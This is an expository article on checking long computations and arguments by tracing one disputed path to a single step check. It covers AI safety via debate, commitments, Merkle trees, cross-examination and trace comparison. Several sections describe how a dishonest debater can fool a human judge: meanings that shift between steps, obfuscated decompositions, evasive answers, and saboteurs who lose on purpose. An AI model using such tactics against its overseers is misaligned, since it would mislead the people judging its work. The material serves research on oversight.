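# Verifying a whole tree of claims by following one disputed path to a single check

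## Checking a tree of answers by following one dispute

A judge can check the result of a long computation or argument without redoing it if two parties disagree about the result and will say where. The two trace their disagreement through smaller and smaller parts, and the judge examines only the small step at which they stop. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, study this method as refereed games. Cryptographers call it refereed delegation of computation, and AI safety researchers call it debate.

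The object under dispute is a *claim tree*: a question with a claimed answer, the sub-questions and answers on which that answer rests, the answers on which those rest, and so on down to steps small enough to check directly. Each answer is a node of the tree, and a node with nothing below it is a leaf. The *claimant* defends the top answer. The *challenger* disputes it and has to say where it is wrong. Both of them argue before a *judge*, whom everyone trusts but who has little time or computing power: a person, say, or a small program. At any node the judge can run a *step check*, which asks whether a leaf is right or, higher up, whether an answer follows from the answers directly below it. Running the step check at every node is *whole-tree verification*. The cheaper alternative is *descent*, which means moving from a disputed answer to a disputed answer below it, again and again, until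 one step check remains. (Complexity theorists call the two parties provers and the judge a verifier; in papers on debate the parties are often Alice and Bob.)

### Eight numbers

Take the numbers 3, 8, 5, 1, 7, 2, 6 and 4. They sum to 36. The claimant says 37, and the challenger objects.

The claimant now has to give the sum of each half, and reports 17 for the first four numbers and 20 for the last four. These add up to 37, so the error must be in one of the halves. The challenger, who has also done the sums, accepts the 17 and disputes the 20. To support the 20, the claimant reports that 7 and 2 make 9, and that 6 and 4 make 11. The challenger accepts the 9 and disputes the 11. Neither side disputes the 6 and the 4, which are original numbers, so the judge only has to add them. The sum is 10, not 11, so the claimant loses.

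| Numbers added | Claimant's sum | True sum | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | 37 | 36 | disputes |
| 3, 8, 5, 1 | 17 | 17 | accepts |
| 7, 2, 6, 4 | 20 | 19 | disputes |
| 7, 2 | 9 | 9 | accepts |
| 6, 4 | 11 | 10 | disputes |

Summing eight numbers takes seven additions, and the judge did one. For 1,048,576 numbers, the full sum takes 1,048,575 additions, while the challenger needs 19 choices to narrow the dispute to a single pair, and the judge still adds only once. Only the judge saves work, because the claimant and the challenger each still compute the full sum. The challenger has to do so to know which half to dispute.

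The dispute can also end higher up. If the claimant had reported the true halves, 17 and 19, but still insisted on 37, the challenger would have accepted both halves and disputed their sum. The judge would have checked only that addition.

Both cases follow from the fact that if an answer is wrong, either an answer directly below it is wrong or it does not follow from the answers below it. The same holds for each wrong answer further down, so in a finite tree, tracing wrong answers downward must end at a step that fails its own check. The claimant must not change its answers midway. If it could respond to the challenge on the 20 by moving the error into the other half, the challenger would never find it.

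*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a larger example. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to 2<sup>n</sup>, and how many there are up to half of that. If her total is a lie, she must be lying about one of the two halves, and Bob says which. She then gives the count at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For n = 64, the range holds about 18 billion billion numbers, and 64 halvings reduce it to one. The judge also does the addition and subtraction at every level, whereas in the game with eight numbers the challenger checks the sums and objects if the parts do not add up to the whole.

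### Completeness and soundness

A procedure of this kind has to work in both directions. *Completeness* means that an honest claimant can defend a true claim, and *soundness* that the procedure catches a false one, with a stated probability. The formal version in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, uses two numbers, c and s, with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0:

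- If the top answer is true, the judge accepts it with probability at least c when the honest claimant defends it, whatever the challenger does.
- If the top answer is false, the judge accepts it with probability at most s when the honest challenger disputes it, whatever the claimant does.

The dishonest side may use unlimited computing time, while the honest side must work within a fixed limit. The definition makes precise the hope that telling the truth in a debate is easier than lying.

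For the sum, c = 1 and s = 0 because addition is deterministic. If the judge sometimes errs, c and s fall between 0 and 1, and taking the majority of several runs can help. For example, if each of three independent runs is right with probability 2/3, the majority is right with probability 20/27, or about 74 percent.

Soundness depends on who the challenger is. Suppose a careless challenger disputes the 17 instead of the 20, and then disputes the claimant's sum for 3 and 8. The judge adds 3 and 8, gets 11 as the claimant did, and the claimant wins with a false total. This is consistent with the definition of soundness, which covers only disputes with the honest challenger, who would have disputed the 20. A soundness theorem therefore does not protect a judge whose actual challenger is lazy, incompetent or absent.

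### Contracts and code

The method is most useful when each step takes effort to check, usually the attention of a qualified person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate doubly-efficient debate with a language model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and judging whether it is takes a human. Training the model would require verdicts on many long drafts, and having experts read each one in full would be far too expensive. With a debate, a human rater sees only a small number of sentences, and that number stays the same however long the contract is. The guarantee holds only if the debating models can write out their reasoning in a form that people could, with enough patience, have checked in full.

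The steps in a dispute need not be arithmetic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to a program, and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step on that input and arrives at the right value. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a function from a software library, and denies that the library function behaves as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A human judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the pull request.

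In this case, the two systems wrote out only the branch of the claim tree they were arguing about. In the doubly-efficient protocols of 2023, by contrast, the debaters have to write out the complete argument, which for a pull request would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Recursive debate, in which the parties break a claim into smaller claims as they go, lets them skip everything they do not dispute.

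### Finding an error, picking a winner, learning the truth

A person might run such a dispute to find an error, to decide which party wins, or to learn whether the top answer is true. A protocol can achieve one of these without the others, although in the sum example they all seem to happen together.

Finding an error is the most modest aim and the most secure. A judge who has added 6 and 4 knows that the claimant's tree contains a mistake and where it is, but not yet whether the total is wrong. Suppose the claimant had given the correct total, 36, and backed it with half-sums of 16 and 20, whose errors cancel. The challenger could follow the same path through the 20 to the same faulty addition, and the claimant would lose even though its total was correct. An honest claimant cannot lose this way, because it reports true sums at every level.

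Deciding who wins requires a rule that turns the outcome of one check into a verdict on the whole dispute. In the protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes, the judge settles just the disputed claim and awards the debate to whichever party was right about it. Naming a winner matters most for training AI systems, because training needs a reward for each side at the end of every debate. But a judge need not always name one. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) also considers a judge who may answer "I don't know who won" but must never declare the loser the winner. It finds that such a judge can handle the same class of problems as one who always decides and sometimes accepts a false claim.

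To conclude from a win that the top answer is true, the judge needs a further premise about the parties, which theorists mostly assume. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, assume that the prover who is right follows the protocol honestly and that only the other may cheat. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which applies the idea to measuring the quality of machine-learning models that the judge cannot look inside, also assumes two powerful provers, one of whom is honest. Under that assumption, a win establishes that the top answer is true, up to the stated probability of error.

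Irving and colleagues propose that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim that must be tested in each setting because it can't be assumed of trained AI systems. If it holds, a single path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree. They compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, yet an onlooker can learn something about which moves were good from one game between strong players. The opponents' strength matters in both cases, since an onlooker would learn very little from a game between two beginners.

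What the judge may infer from the challenger's silence depends on the same premise. In doubly-efficient debate, no human takes part after training, and the user trusts the claimant's output as long as the challenger points out no flaw. That is reasonable if the challenger would have found a flaw if there were one. But according to the 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, a dishonest party in recursive debate can break an easy problem into pieces so hard that its opponent cannot find the flaw, even though both sides know there is one. The challenger may then be right that the claimant's argument fails but have no error to show the judge.

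### Origins

Following one disputed path down a tree is decades older than its use with AI. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) studies an idealised computer that can branch in two ways. At an "existential" branch it accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance, and at a "universal" branch only if all of them do. If we read this as a game in which the claimant moves at existential branches and the challenger at universal ones, two of the paper's proofs already contain the procedure. The first checks whether a machine can get from one state to another within k steps. It guesses a state in the middle and checks both halves, of k/2 steps each, in the same way, until at most one step is left. The second works backwards from a symbol that a computation supposedly wrote at a given place and time. The alternating machine guesses the four symbols from the previous moment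 that determine it, rejects if the later symbol does not follow from them, and then examines any one of the four. Chandra and colleagues proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those an ordinary computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, even if it needs exponential time.

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz later introduced refereed games, in which two provers with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides and an efficient verifier exchanges private messages with each. Kol and Raz recount that Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that games with one round can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and games with polynomially many rounds can decide exactly those in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Condon and colleagues had meanwhile asked how much of a debate the judge has to follow, using the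 example of a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that, in the right format, a constant number of randomly chosen bits is enough for any problem in PSPACE.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), turned the idea into working software for cloud computing. A weak client gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest. Their prototype, Quin, ran ordinary Windows programs. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe how it settles disputes in *VerSum* (2014). When two servers return different results, the client requests the state of the computation at the halfway point from both. If the states match, it requests the state at the three-quarter point, and if not, at the quarter point. It continues this way until it finds two consecutive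 states where the servers agree on the first and differ on the second. The honest server can then show that it computed that step correctly.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debates between two AI systems with a human judge. They offered the old theorem about PSPACE as an analogy, though they didn't expect trained systems to reach that far. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by watching an optimal debate, but only questions in NP, presumably a much smaller class, by checking a single party's answer. Their debaters had unlimited computing power, whereas the honest debater in the doubly-efficient protocols of 2023 needs only polynomial time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. They show that log(s) + 3 bits are enough for any function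 that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, which is about 23 bits for a million gates, using base 2.

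## Fixing the answers before the search begins

In the dispute over the eight numbers, the claimant backed its false total of 37 with half-sums of 17 and 20. Suppose the claimant could change these sums after the challenger disputed the 20. It could switch to 18 and 19, moving the error into the left half. The two sums still add up to 37, and the right half, which the two sides examine next, really does sum to 19. The claimant can then give true sums at every remaining step and win with a false total.

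To prevent this, the claimant must fix the answers directly below a disputed node before the challenger chooses among them. A *commitment* is anything that stops a party from changing an answer after learning which part the judge will examine. It can be a plain statement on the record, a file that nobody can edit, a short code computed from the answers, or a way of questioning a party that does not know what its opponent has disputed.

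### One level at a time

The claimant does not have to fix the whole tree at once. When the challenger disputes the 20, the claimant may not yet have worked out its sums for 7 and 2 and for 6 and 4. It can choose them after the dispute begins and put the extra 1 in either pair. This doesn't help the claimant, because the four numbers sum to 19. Once the claimant has stated both sums, either at least one is wrong or they don't add up to 20, and the challenger can say which. The same reasoning applies at every level below.

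Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this order in the simplest of their 2023 doubly-efficient protocols, which searches a computation by repeatedly halving it. The claimant writes out the machine's complete state at the midpoint, including its memory, and gives the next midpoint only after the challenger has chosen a half. A computation of 2<sup>20</sup> steps, about a million, takes 20 such rounds. The judge has to read every state the claimant provides, so if the machine has a megabyte of memory, the judge reads about 20 megabytes, which a computer can do in an instant but a person can't.

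The claimant can safely supply the deeper answers later as long as each claim can be understood alone. "7, 2, 6 and 4 sum to 20" means the same thing whatever the claimant said about the other half. In the machine example, both claims refer to the middle state, where the first half ends and the second half starts. They are precise only because the claimant wrote that state out in full. If the claimant had described it roughly, they could defend the first half with one state in mind and the second half with another. Claims that share an object too large or too vague to write out therefore need a stronger commitment than a statement at each level.

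A challenger that makes detailed claims of its own must also commit to them before the search begins. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes TrueBit, a system for settling disputes about computations on Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by many computers. The paper gives an example in which the claimant says that the product of matrices A and B is C. The challenger says that one entry of C is wrong and must list the running sums that lead to a different value. The claimant can defend itself by naming a running sum that does not follow from the one before. The judges then check a single multiplication and addition. If the challenger could change its running sums after hearing which one was in question, a false alarm might succeed.

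### Writing everything out first

The claimant can also write down every step before the challenger says anything. The challenger then points to one place, and the judge reads that place and the few entries it depends on. Because each state appears only once in the transcript, the claimant cannot mean two different things by it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge's effort then no longer grows with the machine's memory, because the judge never reads a complete state. Their later paper on how many bits a judge must inspect uses the same procedure for logic circuits. The judge reads the address of the disputed gate and then three more bits, for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. In that paper they call the procedure cross-examination, a name debate researchers had earlier used for questioning separate copies of a debater.

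The claimant now has to produce the whole transcript, and the judge has to be sure that nobody edits it afterwards. For arguments in ordinary language, the main obstacle is length. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) proposed that each debater first write out a detailed argument in terms the judge can understand. During the debate, either side could quote a short passage from the other's text and demand the sentences that support it. Someone replied in the same discussion that this works and is close to how people would run debates in practice, but that it covers only arguments short enough to write down. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the method reaches only the class MA, not PSPACE as originally hoped. MA is roughly the class of problems whose solutions someone can write down and then check in polynomial time using random choices.

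### Hashes and Merkle trees

A judge who cannot store a million states can store a 32-byte hash of them, which is enough to detect whether the claimant later changes any. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Two different pieces of data with the same hash are a *collision*, and a good hash function makes collisions too hard for anyone to find. If the claimant publishes the hash of a document today and the document itself tomorrow, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The claimant therefore cannot swap in a different document without being caught, a property cryptographers call *binding*.

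A Merkle tree binds the claimant to all the states and lets the judge check any one without needing the rest. A single hash of all the states together would also bind the claimant, but the judge would need every state to check one. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how to build the tree. The claimant hashes each state separately, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many. It repeats this until a single hash remains, the *root*, which takes 20 rounds of pairing for 2<sup>20</sup> states. The claimant publishes only the root.

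To *open* a leaf is to prove that a particular state is at a particular position. The claimant supplies the state and, for each of the 20 levels, the hash that the judge needs to compute the next one up. The judge hashes the state, joins the result with the first supplied hash, hashes again, and continues to the top, accepting if the final hash equals the published root. The state's position determines whether its hash goes on the left or the right at each level, so the claimant cannot pass off state 700 as state 701. With 32-byte hashes, the path takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the state hashes would take more than 33 million. In a tree of four leaves, opening the third requires the hash of the fourth leaf and the joint hash of the first two.

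If a claimant could open the same place with two different states, the judge's two calculations would start from different data and end at the same root. At some level, two different inputs would then have produced the same hash, which is a collision. The need to find a collision protects the judge against a claimant with realistic computing power, but not against one with unlimited computing power, which theorems about debate usually allow.

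Teutsch and Reitwießner describe what a cheater could do with collisions. It could replace two consecutive states with fakes that have the same roots. The challenger would see nothing wrong with the roots, and the judges would confirm that one fake state leads to the other. For a hash of any given length, collisions also become likely by accident if the task is large enough. Longer hashes make them rarer, and publishing complete states rules them out at a much higher price. (With 32-byte hashes, an accidental collision becomes likely only after about 2<sup>128</sup> of them, far more than any real computation would produce.)

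A root does not reveal the data beneath it, so a claimant could publish 32 random bytes as a root. Both TrueBit and the tournaments of Nehab and Teixeira therefore set deadlines, and a party that does not supply the requested data in time loses.

How much of the computation the parties should fix at the start depends on how many parties there are. Two parties can begin with just the hash of the final state and give the intermediate hashes one level at a time as the search proceeds. This fails with many parties, as Nehab and Teixeira found when they tried to arrange disputes as a knockout tournament. A saboteur can give the same correct final hash as the honest party, enter a dispute on its behalf, lie about an intermediate state and lose on purpose. The judge cannot then eliminate everyone who gave that final hash without eliminating the honest party too. If the judge instead lets parties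 who gave the same final hash disagree about intermediate states, a group of saboteurs can force it to check every step, which saves no work over doing the computation itself.

The remedy is a *computation hash*, the root of a Merkle tree over the states at all the steps. Parties who publish the same computation hash have committed to the same state at every step, so any of them can answer for the others. The judge asks for the two hashes below a node and rejects them unless they hash to that node's hash, so a saboteur among the parties cannot pass off false ones.

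Hashing the machine's memory after every instruction is slow, so Nehab and Teixeira have the parties commit in stages. In a test computation of about 10.2 billion instructions, the parties first committed only to every 2<sup>24</sup>th state, or about 600 states. This raised the running time from 109 to 250 seconds. Once the search had narrowed the dispute to the stretch between two of those states, the parties committed to more closely spaced states within it.

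### Words that change their meaning

A hash fixes the exact wording of a claim, but if that wording is vague, the claimant can still change what it means. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe how this undermined debates they ran at OpenAI, in which each side had only 250 characters for an argument about a physics puzzle.

One of their small examples concerns prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the claimant says there are five. It might argue that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but adding them to the first three counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the only prime left is 7. The count of two and the addition are each correct under one reading of "between", but no single reading makes both correct.

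In general, the claimant argues that Y is true because X is true and X implies Y. But X has two reasonable meanings, one that is true but does not imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. If the challenger attacks the truth of X, the claimant says it meant the first. If the challenger attacks the step from X to Y, the claimant says it meant the second. The effect is the same as replacing 17 and 20 with 18 and 19, except that the written argument stays the same. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

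In one of the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and the displacement of the iceberg with its air stays the same. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could also mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and "weight" had two possible meanings, because the air buoys the iceberg up slightly.

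The honest debater could try to explain that the phrase had changed meaning between steps. This sometimes worked, but not reliably, and an explanation long enough to be clear used up the judge's attention. Asking the opponent which meaning it intended is enough when there are only two, but when the debaters don't have the space to define the concept precisely, the dishonest one will always have several readings left. The judge also can't simply rule against whoever is vague, because the honest debater has too little space to be precise either.

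Barnes and colleagues give a formal version of the problem. A machine runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and each of its states is longer than everything the judge can read. The claimant describes the state at the start, in the middle and at the end. In the first round, the middle state that really follows from the start differs in at least one bit from the one needed to reach the false end. The challenger asks for that bit and then knows which half to dispute. In the next round, the challenger may have only a description of the state at each end of the disputed half. Exponentially many middle states may then fit some reading of the earlier description, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the later one, even if none fits both. In that case, no practical number of questions will show which half is wrong. A Merkle tree does not help either, because the debaters in this formal version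 have unlimited computing power and could find collisions.

### Questioning separate copies

Barnes and colleagues' solution is *cross-examination*. Each time a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about what has happened in the debate since or which branch is now in dispute. Under their rules, questions and answers may each have up to 200 characters. The questioner can ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on answers that neither side presents.

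In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If the copy usually says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, since a change in the ice's share does not imply that water spills over. If it usually says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. Consistent answers therefore show the challenger where the argument fails, and if the answers vary, the challenger can quote two that contradict each other. In the debate about primes, the dishonest debater answered that "between 5 and 10" meant more than 5 and at most 10, and then had to defend a count of two primes when that range contains only one.

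A debater might also refuse to choose, or complain that the question makes no sense. Barnes and colleagues hope that the challenger can then rephrase the question and, if necessary, quote the evasive replies. They also argue that a debater who will not say whether C is true can hardly rely on C later, because its opponent can show the judge the refusal. They still think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency could defeat the method.

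For the machine with unreadable states, cross-examination works as though the claimant had written down every state at the start. For each bit of each state, the challenger treats the most common answer among the claimant's copies as the claimant's commitment. It follows the error down to a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the claimant shows the judge the bits its copies would give, the step fails the check. If it changes a bit to make the step look right, the challenger asks copies from the start of the debate for that bit and shows the judge a contradictory answer. When a copy gives its usual answer more than half the time, the chance that none of ten copies gives it is below 1 in 1,000.

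In the iceberg debate, the challenger could ask one question and wait for the answer, but here it has to know the claimant's answers about machine states that are far too large to ask about bit by bit. Barnes and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows. If a debater would answer a question consistently, its opponent knows the answer, and if not, the opponent knows how likely each answer is. Two runs of the same language model may come close to meeting this assumption, but two people, or two models from different developers, do not.

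Copying a debater is easy when it is a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one can run several instances of the model or, with fewer resources, question the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes for copying. In one, a debater whose opponent gives an unexpected answer can return to the point where the disputed statement was made and choose again, now that the answer is fixed. If a debate ends without either side going back, both could predict every answer they needed, which has the same effect as a commitment. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

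Another substitute uses teams of two. When a debater suspects that the opponent has adapted an answer to suit the dispute, the opponent's partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement, answers the same question. The suspicious debater's partner then guesses which answer came from whom, and a correct guess wins the debate. A reader objected that a team about to lose should demand this test whatever the answer was, because even a blind guess is right half the time. *Debate update* keeps the teammate who answers without having seen the later debate.

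It is also unclear how AI systems would behave if developers trained them under these rules. A dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with one another in ways that its opponent, also a copy, cannot predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they cannot coordinate in secret, and whatever a player can work out about its teammate, its opponents can work out too. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would want to change its own, so training might be unstable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether cross-examination can be combined with prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol without counterarguments.

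### Proofs too long to write down

Cross-examination extends what debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP. In an ordinary debate, everything the judge relies on fits into a transcript of polynomial length. A computer with polynomial memory could determine the winner by trying all possible debates one at a time, so such debates cannot settle anything beyond PSPACE. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It includes all of PSPACE and is presumably larger.

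For example, take a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points and a short program that computes whether any two of them are linked. The claimant says the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Nobody could write such a colouring down. The challenger names two linked points and asks one copy of the claimant for the colour of the first and another copy for the colour of the second. The judge then checks that the answers differ.

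Questioning separate copies of the claimant commits it to one colouring, even though no one writes that colouring out. A single claimant that heard the questions about two linked points could make up a different colour for each. Copies that each hear only one question have to answer from a colouring they already share, and if no valid colouring exists, that colouring gives some pair of linked points the same colour. If the copies answer at random instead, the challenger asks several of them about the same point until two disagree.

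*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines a method as reaching a complexity class if a judge limited to polynomial time can follow some strategy under which every optimal model answers all problems in the class correctly. The judge may be unable to verify those answers. One commenter objected that no one can build machines that play optimally on such problems, so proofs about optimal play do not establish that real systems are safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited data gives some reason to trust it.

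Barnes and Christiano later found support for the objection. They note that both the PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what is in MA. In the network example, the challenger would have to find one badly coloured pair among 2<sup>100</sup> points, and knowing that such a pair exists does not help to find it.

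### Choosing a method

For a computation with exact states, a Merkle tree is usually the best choice, because it binds the claimant to every state with little work for the judge. If an argument in words is short enough, the claimant can write it all out, and cross-examination can then expose terms that change their meaning.

| Method | What the claimant does | Cost with 2<sup>20</sup> states | Where it fails |
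|---|---|---|---|
| Level by level | states the middle of the disputed part, then waits for the challenger's choice | the judge reads about 20 complete states | states too large or too vague to write out |
| Full transcript | writes down every step before the dispute | the claimant writes out the whole computation, the judge reads one small part | arguments too long to write down |
| Merkle tree | publishes a 32-byte root and opens leaves on request | the claimant hashes every state, the judge reads 640 bytes for each leaf besides the leaf itself | hash collisions, vague wording |
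| Cross-examination | answers through copies that do not know what is in dispute | the copies answer questions, the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes | evasive answers, or a challenger that cannot predict them |

None of these methods makes an answer true. A claimant can build a valid Merkle tree over false states, and copies of a dishonest debater can answer every question consistently from the same false account. Nehab and Teixeira tested their tournament on a program that calculates the electricity bills of 100 households. They set one honest machine against 300 dishonest ones, which altered a household's consumption data before or after the program checked the data's signature, or changed the result at the end. Committing to a false run was as easy as committing to the true one. The honest machine won because every false run that a machine committed to contained a step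 that failed its check.

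## Searching for the first wrong step

In a false run of Nehab and Teixeira's experiment, the faulty step was one among more than 10 billion. There are two ways for the judge to reach it. In *trace comparison*, both parties commit to a complete record of the computation, called its trace, and the judge finds a place where the two traces diverge. In *challenger-led descent*, as in the dispute over the eight numbers, only the claimant states answers, and the challenger says at each level which answer is wrong.

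### Comparing two traces

Two parties start from 1 and apply the same rule 16 times. The rule is x → 3x + 1 mod 17, which means multiplying a number by 3, adding 1 and keeping the remainder after division by 17. The challenger applies it correctly and ends at 1. The claimant makes a mistake at step 11, writing 12 instead of 10, then applies the rule correctly from there and ends at 11.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
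|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 1 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claimant | 1 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 11 |

The judge has not seen this table and knows only the starting number and the two results. The search goes as follows:

1. Begin with the interval from step 0, where the parties agree, to step 16, where they disagree.
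2. Ask both parties for their number in the middle of the interval. If the numbers match, keep the second half. If they differ, keep the first half.
3. Repeat until the interval is one step long.
4. Apply the rule to the agreed number at its start. A party whose next number differs from the result is wrong.

| Midpoint | Challenger | Claimant | Result | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 15 | agree | 8 to 16 |
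| 12 | 14 | 3 | disagree | 8 to 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | agree | 10 to 12 |
| 11 | 10 | 12 | disagree | 10 to 11 |

The parties agree that the number at step 10 is 3. The judge computes 3·3 + 1 = 10, so the claimant's 12 is wrong. This took four comparisons and one application of the rule instead of 16.

The search works because the parties agree at the start of every interval and disagree at the end. Once the interval has shrunk to one step, they have applied the same rule to the same number and got different results, so at most one of them can be right.

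The claimant's trace has six wrong numbers, from step 11 to step 16, but only one wrong step. If the judge had checked step 14, it would have passed, because the claimant's 10 at step 13 does lead to the value 14 that the claimant wrote. To find the fault, the judge has to check the step that turns a right number into a wrong one.

Halving the interval finds a step where the parties go from agreeing to disagreeing, though not always the earliest one. Suppose the claimant had also gone wrong at step 3 and returned to the true numbers at step 7. The parties would still agree at step 8, and the search would still end at step 11. If the parties have built Merkle trees over their traces, they can find the earliest disagreement. The judge starts at the root and asks each party for the two hashes below it. If the parties' left hashes differ, the judge repeats the comparison in the left subtree.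 If they match, all the states beneath them also match, barring a hash collision, so the judge moves to the right subtree. Either search is enough because the judge needs only one faulty step.

The agreed state of a real machine may fill gigabytes, and the judge holds only its hash. One party then supplies a log of everything the disputed instruction reads and writes, with the Merkle path for each entry. The judge checks each value against the hash, carries out the instruction, updates the hash after every write and compares the result with the hash the party claimed. With this method, a match in Nehab and Teixeira's experiment took about 8 minutes, and the whole tournament of 301 machines took 128 minutes.

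The parties can save work by keeping a copy of the state at the start of the disputed interval. In the example, computing each midpoint from step 0 would take 8 + 12 + 10 + 11 = 41 steps. Continuing from the last agreed number takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. In general, the search takes each party fewer steps than running the whole computation again.

Two traces may also differ in length. Nehab and Teixeira pad the shorter one by repeating its last state. In *Outsourcing Computation* (2019), two agents commit to their computations privately, and the judge settles any difference in length before the search begins by looking at the point where the shorter run ends. If the longer run had also reached a halting state by then, it should have stopped there, and the agent who reported it is lying.

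### What the challenger's trace has to be like

In trace comparison, the challenger does not have to know where the claimant went wrong. It only answers questions about its own trace, and the judge finds the difference, but the challenger's trace has to be correct. Suppose the challenger mistakenly writes 8 instead of 7 at step 5. Since 3·8 + 1 = 25, which is 8 mod 17, its trace stays at 8 until the end. The parties disagree at step 8, agree at step 4, and disagree at steps 6 and 5, so the judge checks step 5. The judge computes 3·2 + 1 = 7, as the claimant said, and the claimant wins even though its final answer of 11 is false.

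Both parties may also be wrong about the same step. If the challenger had written 9 at step 11, the judge would have found that neither 9 nor 12 is correct. In Nehab and Teixeira's two-party search, the judge tests only one party's step, and the other party wins if that step is wrong. This is safe when one party is honest, but if neither is, the winner's answer may also be false.

In *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity*, Agrawal, Neu and colleagues (2022) describe a dispute that both parties can lose. Their program lets a phone find out the current state of Ethereum from several servers, at least one of which is honest. About once a day, a committee of 512 participants hands over to the next by signing the new committee's member list. When two servers report different histories, the phone finds the first committee on which they disagree and asks each server for the signatures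 of the previous committee, the last one they agree on. A server loses if it cannot show signatures from more than half of that committee (for Ethereum, two thirds). If both servers can, the committee has signed two different successors. An honest majority would never do that, so the phone treats that committee as already false and rejects both servers.

Trace comparison also needs a computation with only one correct trace, because it treats every difference as an error by one of the parties. Nehab and Teixeira use a simulated computer that has no outside source of randomness and passes through the same states on any hardware. By contrast, two good lawyers drafting the same contract will differ in the first sentence without either making an error, so a judge would learn nothing from that difference.

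### Letting the challenger choose

Challenger-led descent requires no second trace. It goes like this:

1. The claimant states the answers directly below the disputed one.
2. The challenger disputes one of these answers, or says that the disputed answer does not follow from them.
3. If the challenger has disputed one of the answers below, return to step 1 with that answer.
4. Otherwise, or if the disputed answer is a leaf, the judge runs the step check. The claimant wins if it passes.

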